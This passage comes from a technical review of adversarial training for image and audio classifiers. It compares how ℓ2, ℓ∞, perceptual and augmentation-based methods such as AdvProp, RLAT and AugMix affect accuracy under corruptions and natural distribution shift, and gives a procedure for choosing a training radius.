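| Ordinary | 86.6 | 5.9 | 33.2 | 16.6 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 86.5 | 5.0 | 33.2 | 18.1 |
| ℓ2 adversarial | 86.3 | 5.5 | 33.2 | 17.7 |
| Relaxed perceptual | 86.5 | 6.3 | 33.1 | 17.7 |
| Fast perceptual | 71.5 | 5.4 | 34.6 | 17.7 |

ImageNet-A consists of real photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The stylized images are synthetic versions of ordinary photographs, repainted by a program in other styles. The two perceptual methods are forms of adversarial training that measure the size of an image change by its effect on a network's internal features rather than by pixel distance.

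Adversarial training with the two standard norms did not change accuracy on ImageNet-R, lowered it slightly on ImageNet-A and raised it by 1 to 1.5 points on the stylized pictures. Kireev and colleagues note that tuning on each target dataset would have given better results, but a user rarely has labelled pictures from the shift in advance. Accuracy on ImageNet-R rose most when relaxed perceptual training was combined with training on stylized pictures, reaching 37.0%, compared with 35.1% for training on stylized pictures alone.

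The fast perceptual network beat the ordinary network on ImageNet-R despite losing 15 points of clean accuracy. This result and the denoising network's suggest that stronger adversarial training may help with drawings and sculptures, which keep an object's outline but not its natural texture. That would fit the shift from fine detail to broad patterns that Yin and colleagues described, but two networks are not much evidence.

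### Why adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds

A spurious feature, such as the water behind a duck, is a pattern that correlates with the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. Unlike non-robust features, spurious features can be hard to attack, because a tiny change to the pixels can't turn a lake into a meadow. Moayeri and colleagues argue that adversarial training therefore pushes classifiers towards spurious features.

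In their linear model, a weighted sum ⟨X, θ⟩ of the features X predicts a number Y. Only the core features influence Y, while the spurious ones are correlated with the core features. For any weights θ, the worst squared error that an attacker can cause is

max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of ( Y − ⟨X + δ, θ⟩ )² = ( |Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖_q )², where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The attack adds ε‖θ‖_q to the size of every error, where q depends on the attacker's norm, so adversarial training favours weights with a small ‖θ‖_q. For example, if one core feature equals Y and one spurious feature is a perfect copy of it in the training data, then putting all the weight on the core feature predicts Y perfectly, and so does splitting the weight equally between the two.

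| Norm of the attack | What ‖θ‖_q measures | Core only, θ = (1, 0) | Split, θ = (½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 (sum of all changes) | largest weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | 1 | 0.71 |
| ℓ∞ | sum of absolute weights | 1 | 1 |

Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, using the spurious feature helps because the attacker must divide the budget between two features. An ℓ∞ attacker can change both by the full amount, so splitting the weight between them doesn't help. But if the spurious feature is three times as large as the core one, a weight of ⅓ on it alone also predicts Y perfectly. This reduces the sum of the weights from 1 to ⅓, so ℓ∞ training puts no weight on the core feature.

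Real spurious features are imperfect copies, so using them in training adds error but reduces the penalty. Moayeri and colleagues calculated the outcome of this trade-off for two core and three spurious features. As the budget grew, ℓ1 and ℓ2 training put a larger share of the squared weight on the spurious features. ℓ∞ training did so only when the spurious features had the larger scale. When they broke the correlation in the test data, models that used every feature were consistently more vulnerable than models restricted to the core ones.

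The formula for the loss is proved as a theorem, but the findings about the three norms come from these calculations. Core and spurious features are also separate in the model, whereas in a photograph a spurious feature such as colour can be part of the object.

### Tests with swapped backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 ResNets with 18 or 50 layers, adversarially trained on ImageNet under the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm at five radii each. They compared these with ordinary networks of the same two sizes.

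The ImageNet-9 test places objects from nine broad classes on backgrounds taken either from other pictures of the same class or from pictures of a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two shows how much a network relies on the background. The Waterbirds test places land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds, which match the bird in 95% of the training pictures but only half of the test pictures. For Waterbirds, only the last layer of each network was retrained.

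| Test | ℓ2 networks with a larger gap than the ordinary one | ℓ∞ networks with a larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

For a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an ℓ2 radius of 5, random backgrounds reduced ImageNet-9 accuracy by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. The evidence that ℓ2 training increases reliance on backgrounds is strong. For ℓ∞ training, the gap was larger in 11 of 20 cases, about what one would expect if the training had no effect on this reliance, although the gaps tended to grow with the radius. Some of the extra reliance may also come from a general loss of accuracy, since a network that is worse at recognising the object benefits more from using the background.

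Moayeri and colleagues also compared accuracy on ImageNet-C with accuracy on ObjectNet, whose images differ from ImageNet's in background, rotation and viewpoint. Adversarially trained networks kept about the same fraction of their clean accuracy as ordinary networks did on ImageNet-C, but a smaller fraction on ObjectNet. They take this as evidence that adversarial training does harm beyond lowering clean accuracy.

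That comparison is weaker evidence than effective robustness, because we would expect less accurate models to keep a smaller fraction of their accuracy anyway. Suppose a shift divides every model's odds of being right by five. A model with 90% clean accuracy then falls to 64%, keeping 71% of its accuracy, while one with 60% falls to 23%, keeping 38%. The swapped backgrounds are better evidence because they change one thing at a time.

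Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images a slight red or green tint that was correlated with the class. When the test images had the same tints, a stronger correlation made an ordinarily trained network more accurate under attack. The gain in accuracy under attack was up to four times the gain on clean images. A spurious feature can therefore make a network more robust to attacks, so selecting for robust accuracy on unshifted data may favour networks that rely on such features.

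### When ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance on spurious features

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, find conditions under which the effect reverses. They consider a label of +1 or −1, a core feature that always agrees with the label, and a spurious feature that agrees with it with probability ζ. Each feature forms two normally distributed clusters. A feature's separability is the squared distance of a cluster's centre from zero, relative to the spread, so the clusters of a more separable feature are easier to tell apart.

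Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes whenever the network does. Wang and colleagues replace it with two stages:

1. Fit the best linear classifier to the clean data.
2. Attack every training example once, using that classifier, and fit a second classifier to the altered examples.

Both classifiers are then tested on clean data in which the spurious feature no longer correlates with the label. The second is more accurate if the perturbations have reduced its reliance on that feature.

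Training with ℓ2 perturbations gave no reliable improvement. ℓ∞ perturbations helped across a wide range of separabilities when the bias was moderate. When the bias was strong, they helped if the core feature was more separable than the spurious one, but both kinds of perturbation could do harm if the spurious feature was more separable.

A rough calculation, much simpler than their derivation, gives the same pattern for ℓ∞. Suppose every feature has a standard deviation of 1. An attack at ε = 0.1 moves each feature by 0.1 towards the wrong label. Features with a weaker average signal lose a larger share of it, so they become less useful relative to the others.

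| Feature | Cluster centre | Follows the label | Average signal | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 1 | always | 1.0 | 10% |
| Spurious, more separable, strong bias | 2 | 95% | 1.8 | 6% |
| Spurious, more separable, moderate bias | 2 | 70% | 0.8 | 12.5% |
| Spurious, less separable, strong bias | 0.5 | 95% | 0.45 | 22% |

The spurious feature that is both strongly biased and more separable is the only one that loses a smaller share than the core feature, so it is the only one that the attack makes relatively more attractive.

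This analysis contradicts Moayeri and colleagues less than it may seem. In the published calculations, all features have the same variance, so a more separable feature is one with a larger scale. Both papers find that ℓ∞ training does harm when a strongly correlated spurious feature has the larger scale. This analysis adds that ℓ∞ training can help when the bias is moderate. Waterbirds, where 95% of backgrounds match, has a strong bias.

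Wang and colleagues checked their results with linear classifiers on synthetic data with two features. Standard adversarial training, which generates a new attack at every step, gave the same pattern as their two-stage version, so the simplification seems harmless in that setting. They ran no tests on photographs, because nobody has a good way to measure how separable an object is from its background in real data. Their theoretical results also use an attack budget of only 0.01 standard deviations of a feature. The analysis therefore can't yet predict whether adversarial training will help on a real dataset.

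### How robust accuracy itself changes under shift

All the accuracies so far in this section are for unattacked images. A defender may also want to know whether a network still resists attacks when the image distribution shifts. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured this for 706 models by attacking them on shifted images. They gave equal weight to four natural shifts and to the 15 common corruptions.

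| Models | Average fall in robust accuracy | Predicted ceiling under shift |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 18 points | 66% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 points | 71% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 27 points | 43% |

Robust accuracy on the original data strongly predicts robust accuracy under shift. For the ℓ∞ models on CIFAR-10, a straight line accounts for 99% of the variation between models under natural shifts and 98% under corruptions. The slopes are 0.64 and 0.79, so a 10-point gain in robust accuracy on the original test set corresponds to a gain of about 6 points under natural shifts and 8 under corruptions.

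The ceilings in the table are the values these lines reach at 100% robust accuracy on the original data. They are very uncertain, because the best CIFAR-10 model in the benchmark has 71% robust accuracy and the line may bend beyond that. Li and colleagues also found that some shifts, including fog, contrast and ImageNet-A, fit a line less well, especially among the best models. One CIFAR-10 network lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9.

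High robust accuracy doesn't imply high ordinary accuracy under the same shifts. Li and colleagues found no clear correlation between the two kinds of measurement on CIFAR-10, and three of their models show how far apart they can be:

| CIFAR-10 model | Clean | Accuracy under shift | Robust | Robust under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust in the benchmark | 93.25 | 76.04 | 70.76 | 44.49 |
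| TRADES, 2019 | 84.92 | 66.51 | 52.68 | 31.68 |
| Trained for corruptions | 94.75 | 80.39 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The last network, from Kireev and colleagues, has almost no resistance to attacks at 8/255, but without an attack it is 4 points more accurate under shift than the most robust network. Corruptions make up half of the accuracy score under shift, so its lead may not extend to the natural shifts.

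### A favourable case from bird recordings

The clearest gain under natural shift comes from classifying bird sounds. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings that each focus on one bird, then tested them on recordings from fixed microphones in the field, which pick up wind, other noise and several species at once. The networks read each recording as a spectrogram, an image of its frequencies over time. The score is mean average precision (maximum 1), which measures how well a network ranks clips that contain a species above clips that don't, averaged over species.

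On soundscapes from the Powdermill nature reserve, the score of a ConvNeXt network changed with the ℓ∞ training radius as follows:

| Training radius | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

The test recordings are shifted but not attacked. The score peaks at a moderate radius, as corruption accuracy does on CIFAR-10, but doubling the best radius lowers the score very little. For a second network, AudioProtoPNet, the score rose from 0.49 to 0.59 and stayed there at radii from 0.05 to 0.2.

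Heinrich and colleagues used the Powdermill recordings to choose the radius, so the rise from 0.47 to 0.56 probably overstates the benefit. On seven other soundscape datasets, training at a radius of 0.1 raised ConvNeXt's average score only from 0.38 to 0.41 and AudioProtoPNet's from 0.38 to 0.42. ConvNeXt gained most on recordings from the Amazon basin and from Sapsucker Woods, and lost 0.01 on those from Hawaii.

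By another measure, the share of clips that contain the species the network ranked first, ConvNeXt's average rose only from 56% to 57%. The share fell by 8 points on recordings from the High Sierra Nevada and by 5 points on those from Hawaii.

The gain may not come mainly from the attacks on the input. On the Powdermill recordings, two thirds of the gain appears even at an attack radius of 0.001, a thousandth of the standard deviation of the spectrogram values. The adversarial training method also perturbs the network's weights and penalises inconsistent predictions, while the ordinary training did neither. Heinrich and colleagues don't report a version with perturbed weights and unaltered recordings, which would have settled the question.

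The networks also did not become robust at the radius used in training. Every network scored below 0.01 against standard attacks at a radius of 0.05, half the training radius, on a scale where 1 means that an attack does no damage.

Heinrich and colleagues also suggest that adversarial training helps most where the shift is largest. Across the seven datasets, the rank correlation between the size of the shift and the gain from adversarial training is 0.43 for the method described here and 0.75 for a variant that attacks the network's internal representation. With only seven datasets, neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level.

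## Choosing a radius and a training method for a given use

The best training radius depends on which kinds of images a classifier will receive and how often. Fog and Gaussian noise show this clearly because adversarial training lowers accuracy on fog at every radius but greatly raises it on noise. The table gives accuracies for the ℓ2 networks that Kireev and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, with weighted averages for two hypothetical uses.

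| ℓ2 training radius | Fog | Gaussian noise | Half fog, half noise | Nine parts fog, one part noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5 | 47.1 | 67.8 | 84.4 |
| 0.01 | 86.7 | 59.6 | 73.2 | 84.0 |
| 0.05 | 80.8 | 76.0 | 78.4 | 80.3 |
| 0.1 | 77.5 | 83.4 | 80.5 | 78.1 |
| 0.2 | 71.5 | 85.1 | 78.3 | 72.9 |
| 0.5 | 61.5 | 83.8 | 72.7 | 63.7 |

If half the images are foggy and half are noisy, 0.1 is the best radius tested, with accuracy almost 13 points higher than ordinary training. If only a tenth are noisy, ordinary training is best, and a radius of 0.1 would lower accuracy by 6 points. Ordinary training is best only when noisy images make up less than about 13% of the total. A radius of 0.1 is best when their share is between about a third and 72%, and 0.2 is best above 85%. The usual radius, 0.5, is not the best choice for any mixture of the two, because it gives lower accuracy than 0.2 on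 both corruptions.

Most classifiers will also receive many clean pictures. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training with a radius of 0.1 lowers accuracy by 1.5 points on clean pictures and raises it by 8.8 on the benchmark's corruptions, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 15% of pictures are corrupted. If all the corruptions have the mildest severity, where the gain is 3.5 points, that threshold rises to 30%.

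These figures are for CIFAR-10, and the balance can be very different on other data. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, trained networks from scratch on five sets of small medical images, using an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 for adversarial training. On retinal scans, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 82.9% to 72.6% but raised accuracy on corrupted scans from 27.7% to 60.9%. It would therefore improve overall accuracy if more than about 24% of scans were corrupted. On tissue slides the gain was smaller, and more than 37% of images would have to be corrupted. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, adversarial training did not improve accuracy on corrupted images. Mouton and colleagues tested only one radius and no image augmentation aimed at corruptions, so a better choice may exist for all of these datasets.

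### A selection procedure

Nobody can do these sums without first describing the use. A reasonable order is:

1. Decide whether to expect an attacker. If so, fix the norm, the evaluation radius and the lowest acceptable robust accuracy before training anything.
2. List the ordinary conditions the classifier will meet, including clean pictures, and estimate how common each one is.
3. Train networks at several radii, including zero. Discard any that miss the minimum robust accuracy on validation pictures under a strong attack such as AutoAttack.
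4. From the rest, choose the network with the highest weighted accuracy on validation corruptions.
5. Test that network on separate data, and report its clean accuracy, its robust accuracy at the stated radius and its accuracy on each corruption.

The first step can matter a lot. Among the ℓ∞ networks of Sridhar and colleagues, requiring at least 60% robust accuracy at 4/255 leads to a training radius of 3/255 and 81.3% accuracy on corrupted images, whereas requiring at least 50% at 8/255 leads to a radius of 10/255 and 72.6%. Guarding against the larger attack when nobody will make it would therefore lower corruption accuracy by almost 9 points.

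If the attacker's budget is uncertain, evaluating at a single radius can be misleading. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) propose expected robustness in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*. This is accuracy averaged over all budgets from zero to the largest one considered. They compared two versions of a vision transformer on photographs of dog breeds. The first had 56.4% clean accuracy and 20.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, and the second had 70.7% and 15.7%. The second has the higher average, 41.6% against 36.9%. The average suits a defender who considers small and large attacks about equally likely. The first is still the better choice against an attacker who always uses the full budget.

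The last step needs separate data because the best of several validation scores is usually a little too high. When Kireev and colleagues repeated one method, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If nine equally good radii had scores that varied by chance that much, the best score would be about 0.3 points too high on average. This bias is small compared with the 8.8-point gain on CIFAR-10, but it is larger than the 0.2-point gain from ℓ∞ training on ImageNet-100. The bias increases with the number of settings tried, which ranged from three to eight, depending on the method, in their CIFAR-10 searches.

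Tuning on the wrong conditions can do more damage than luck. None of the four corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supply for tuning is much like fog. Tuning on them selects a radius of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, and a model trained at that radius does 6 points worse than an ordinarily trained one in the mostly foggy example. A user who expects fog should include foggy images in the validation set, made from different pictures than those in the final test. The test should also include some types of corruption that were not used in training or tuning, to measure how well the classifier handles unexpected conditions.

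### AdvProp

The fog-and-noise table assumes ordinary adversarial training, and other methods can give a better exchange. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, start from batch normalization, a common type of layer that rescales each internal feature by its mean and variance over the current batch. They argue that clean and attacked pictures have different statistics, so a single set of means and variances suits neither. Their method, AdvProp, keeps two sets:

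1. Attack a batch of clean pictures, with the network using the normalization layers reserved for attacked pictures.
2. Compute the loss on the clean pictures with the main normalization layers, and on the attacked ones with the reserved layers.
3. Update the network to lower the sum of the two losses. All the other layers are shared.
4. After training, discard the reserved layers.

On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of the large network EfficientNet-B7 from 84.5% to 85.2% and lowered its mean corruption error from 59.4 to 52.9. With a ResNet-50, AdvProp raised clean accuracy by 0.4 points, while training on clean and attacked images with shared normalization lowered it by 3.2 points.

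The best radius also depended on the size of the network. The smallest EfficientNet had its highest clean accuracy at 1/255, which was 0.5 points above its result at 4/255. EfficientNet-B7 did 0.2 points better at 4/255 than at 1/255. These differences are small, but a radius tuned on a small trial network may be too low for a larger one.

In Kireev and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, AdvProp's overall accuracy on corrupted images was 82.9%, slightly below that of ℓ2 training. But it was 88.2% accurate on fog, almost the same as ordinary training, and 77.0% accurate on Gaussian noise. Its accuracy would therefore be 82.6% on an equal mix of fog and noise and 87.1% on nine parts fog to one part noise, higher than for any radius in the table on either mix. ℓ2 training at radius 0.1 is more accurate only when noise makes up more than about 63% of the images.

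AdvProp is a method for improving accuracy, and the trained network uses the normalization meant for clean images. Anyone who expects an attacker would need to measure the network's robust accuracy before relying on it.

### Relaxed perceptual adversarial training

Pixel distance is a poor guide to how different two pictures look. Moving a photograph sideways by a pixel barely changes its appearance but can produce a large ℓ2 distance. Perceptual training uses a distance called LPIPS, which compares a network's internal features for the two pictures:

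d(x, x′)² = sum over layers l of αₗ × ‖φₗ(x) − φₗ(x′)‖².

Here φₗ(x) is the list of features at layer l, and αₗ sets that layer's weight. Searching for the worst picture within a given LPIPS distance is slow, because the limit itself depends on a neural network. Kireev and colleagues avoid the search with relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), which alters the internal features directly, whether or not any real picture could produce the altered values. For each batch:

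1. Start with a perturbation of zero at the input and at five points inside the network.
2. Run the pictures through the network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each perturbation.
3. Set each perturbation to its gradient, rescaled to a fixed ℓ2 length εₗ.
4. Run the pictures through again with all the perturbations added, keeping pixel values in their valid range, and update the weights to lower the loss.

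The perturbation at layer l has length εₗ = (1/l) × (dₗ/d_in) × ε, where dₗ is the number of values at layer l and d_in is the number in the input. This length increases with the number of values in the layer and decreases with depth. Kireev and colleagues chose this rule because it worked better than the others they tried.

RLAT took 1.8 hours to train on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.3 for ℓ2 training and 9.4 for an earlier perceptual method. Its corruption accuracy was 84.1%, compared with 83.4% for ℓ2 training. The gain is small but probably real, since three runs averaged 84.0% with little variation. Most of the gain comes from noise and glass blur. RLAT is slightly worse on fog, at 76.7%, so it would not help the user in the foggy example.

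### AugMix and DeepAugment

Training on varied image transformations improves corruption accuracy more than any of these forms of adversarial training, and it doesn't require generating attacks. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that makes three altered copies of a picture, each with one to three random operations such as rotation or reducing the number of colour levels. It blends the copies in random proportions, then blends the result with the original. The blending keeps the picture recognisable, which a long chain of operations can fail to do.

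An optional term in the loss rewards consistent predictions. If p is the network's prediction for the original picture, p₁ and p₂ are its predictions for two AugMix versions, and M is the average of the three, then

loss = L(p, y) + λ × ⅓ × ( KL(p‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M) ).

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The extra term is zero when all three predictions agree, and λ sets its weight.

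DeepAugment, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), passes each picture through a network built for a task such as image compression, with the network's weights and internal signals randomly distorted. The output is a strangely altered version of the original.

Kireev and colleagues compared these methods using an 18-layer ResNet:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100-C |
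|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| ℓ2 adversarial | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |
| RLAT | 93.1 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 48.8 |
| DeepAugment | 94.1 | 85.3 | – | – |
| DeepAugment and RLAT | 93.6 | 87.8 | – | – |
| AugMix | 95.0 | 86.6 | 86.7 | 52.3 |
| AugMix and RLAT | 94.8 | 88.5 | 86.8 | 54.8 |
| AugMix with consistency loss | 95.0 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 59.3 |
| AugMix with consistency loss, and RLAT | 94.8 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 61.1 |

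AugMix with the consistency loss barely lowers accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, so it beats ordinary training even if only 1% of pictures are corrupted. Adding RLAT raises accuracy by another point, compared with 0.4 points for adding plain ℓ2 training instead.

On ImageNet-100, ℓ2 training and RLAT each improve accuracy on corrupted images by only about a point, while AugMix with the consistency loss improves it by almost 12. Adding RLAT to AugMix with the consistency loss gains a further 1.8 points on corrupted images but loses 1.3 on clean ones, so it raises average accuracy only if more than about 42% of images are corrupted.

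Hendrycks and colleagues had reported a much wider gap on CIFAR-10-C, with an average error across four architectures of 27.2% for adversarial training and 12.5% for AugMix. The choice of radius probably explains much of that gap, because Kireev and colleagues found a gap of about 5 points when they tuned the radius for corruptions.

### When training pictures resemble the test

Some of the advantage of augmentation may come from its similarity to the benchmark, as with training on Gaussian noise. Leaving Gaussian noise out of the score doesn't solve the problem, because training on it also helps with the other two kinds of noise. Hendrycks and colleagues removed contrast, brightness and several other operations from AugMix to avoid such overlap, but Kireev and colleagues note that reducing the number of colour levels, which AugMix still does, looks rather like JPEG compression.

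Mintun (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured this similarity and found that it strongly predicts how much an augmentation helps. Recent augmentation methods did significantly worse on new corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports the same limit for pretrained transformers. Further training on blurred images helped only with blur, and further training on noisy images helped only with noise. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so this training suits a user who knows which corruption to expect.

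AugMix's gains also did not extend to the drawings and sculptures of ImageNet-R. In Kireev and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-100 classes, AugMix without the consistency loss was 31.5% accurate on these images, compared with 33.2% for ordinary training.

Augmentation is no substitute for adversarial training if there is an attacker. Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, tested 50-layer ResNets on all the relevant measures, including CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for the same ten classes:

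| Training | Clean | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10.1 | Attack at ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 adversarial | 91.02 | 82.58 | 80.40 | 67.06 |
| AugMix | 96.09 | 87.74 | 89.90 | 0.13 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 95.42 | 92.01 | 89.95 | 2.87 |
| AugMix, DeepAugment and AdversarialAugment | 94.92 | 92.17 | 87.35 | 18.63 |

If no attacker is expected, combining AugMix and DeepAugment is the obvious choice, since it beats adversarial training by more than 9 points on both corrupted and newly collected images. Only the adversarially trained network qualifies if the use requires 50% robust accuracy.

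AdversarialAugment, Calian and colleagues' own method, falls in between. Like DeepAugment, it distorts an image-to-image network, but it searches for the distortion that most raises the classifier's loss. Adding it gives some resistance to attacks and leaves corruption accuracy about the same, but lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 by 2.6 points.

### Starting from a pretrained model

Many users adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch, and few public models are robust. Ngnawé and colleagues found that adversarial training during this adaptation can waste much of what the model has already learned. Across two transformers and five datasets, clean accuracy fell by up to 14% even at a radius of 1/255, and by at least 10% at 4/255. The attacks also delayed learning of the new task. On a dataset of similar-looking aircraft, accuracy at 4/255 stayed below 5% until after the 30th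 pass through the data.

Their remedy is to start with a radius of zero and raise it steadily to the target later in training. For a Swin transformer on the aircraft pictures, this raised clean accuracy from 7.7% to 73.8% and robust accuracy at 4/255 from 4.8% to 32.0%. On easier datasets, the schedule mostly improved clean accuracy, and robust accuracy sometimes fell slightly. A disappointing result at some radius may therefore be due to the schedule rather than to too large a radius.

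Another approach is to change only a few of the model's weights. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) first ran one pass of adversarial training and ranked the weights they searched by the size of their average gradients. They then returned to the pretrained model and trained only the top 5%. They compared this method, SAFT, with adversarial training of all the weights and with LoRA, which trains small added matrices. All three used an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on a pretrained vision transformer. The table gives corruption accuracy, with the relative drop in brackets.

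| Test set | Pretrained, no adversarial training | All weights | LoRA | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 86.81 (9.81%) | 76.16 (10.45%) | 70.73 (11.04%) | 73.98 (10.38%) |
| CIFAR-100-C | 68.51 (20.44%) | 52.85 (17.61%) | 50.19 (17.43%) | 51.99 (16.95%) |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 51.81 (35.99%) | 28.01 (52.38%) | 25.12 (54.76%) | 25.73 (52.70%) |

Every form of adversarial training lowered the model's accuracy on corrupted images, by 10 to 27 points. This fits the earlier CIFAR-10 sweeps, in which 8/255 was far above the best radius for corruptions. Wang and colleagues did not test smaller radii, so their results don't show whether a pretrained transformer would gain from one.

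The relative drop can give the opposite impression. It is the share of clean accuracy that a model loses under corruption, so

corruption accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − relative drop).

On CIFAR-100-C, SAFT has the smallest accuracy drop in the table, 16.95%, and the pretrained model has the largest, 20.44%. But SAFT starts from 62.60% clean accuracy and the pretrained model from 86.10%, so SAFT is 16.5 points less accurate on corrupted images. Even if SAFT's accuracy didn't drop at all, it would be lower than the pretrained model's accuracy on corrupted images.

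The same thing happens under natural distribution shift. Wang and colleagues also tested the three adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10.1 and on the ImageNet photographs in CINIC-10. The relative drops are again in brackets.

| Test set | All weights | LoRA | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 85.04 | 79.51 | 82.55 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 72.80 (14.39%) | 66.50 (16.36%) | 70.00 (15.20%) |
| CINIC-10 | 60.11 (29.31%) | 56.50 (28.94%) | 58.79 (28.78%) |

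On CINIC-10, SAFT has the smallest relative drop, but training all the weights gives higher accuracy. SAFT is more accurate when the shifted images are also attacked. Under 20-step PGD, its accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 is 28.2%, compared with 25.1% for the model with all its weights trained. On the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, SAFT reaches 27.9% and the other model 25.2%. SAFT is therefore the better of the two for a user who expects attacks on unfamiliar images, while a user who expects only corruptions would do better without adversarial training at 8/255.
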